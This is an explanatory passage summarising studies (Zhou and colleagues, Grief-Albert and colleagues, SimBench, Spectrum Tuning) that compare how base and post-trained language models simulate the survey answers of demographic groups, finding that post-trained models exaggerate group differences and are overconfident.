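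Post-trained models often react more strongly to a persona than base models do. In a separate test with age and sex, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the probability of an answer shifted between groups. The post-trained version shifted more in all eight model families. In Qwen3, the average shift rose from 7.8 to 16.0 percentage points. But in six of the eight families, the post-trained version matched the human answers less well. Overconfidence caused most of this mismatch, since moderating all of a model's probabilities by one fixed factor nearly removed the extra error.

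Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found clearer signs of exaggeration in free-text answers. They prompted three base models and their post-trained versions, including two sizes of Olmo 3, to answer 59 survey questions about economics as members of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. A judge model matched each reply to one of the survey's options.

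Differences between groups were about 0.7 times as large as in the human data for the base models and about twice as large for the post-trained models. The base models also reproduced more accurately which pairs of groups were most and least alike, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. This second result is less certain because six groups make only 15 pairs, and the base and post-trained versions of the largest Olmo model had nearly equal correlations. The prompt format may also have contributed to the differences between base and post-trained models, since the base models continued an interview transcript while the post-trained models followed an instruction.

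The post-trained models retained information about what people think. When the larger post-trained Olmo model played individual people, about 43% of its answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with 27% for its base version. But when asked to estimate the distribution directly, the post-trained model had an error of 19%, compared with 22% for the base version. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that answers may vary less when the model plays an assistant that is in turn playing a character, but they note that post-training might simply make replies less random.

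Whether instruction tuning helps a model simulate people's answers also depends on how much those people disagree. *SimBench* (2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions on questions sorted by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 1 means an even split between the options. Instruction tuning improved the simulation where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, the base models did better.

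How the prompt conveys the viewpoint may also matter. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training can reduce in-context steerability, using tests that include imitating a person from a few of that person's earlier answers. Base models learn to continue patterns of examples, whereas the post-trained models that Liu and colleagues tested were trained to follow explicit instructions. Whether a base model or its post-trained version ranks higher could therefore depend on whether the prompt describes a character or gives examples of what that character has said.
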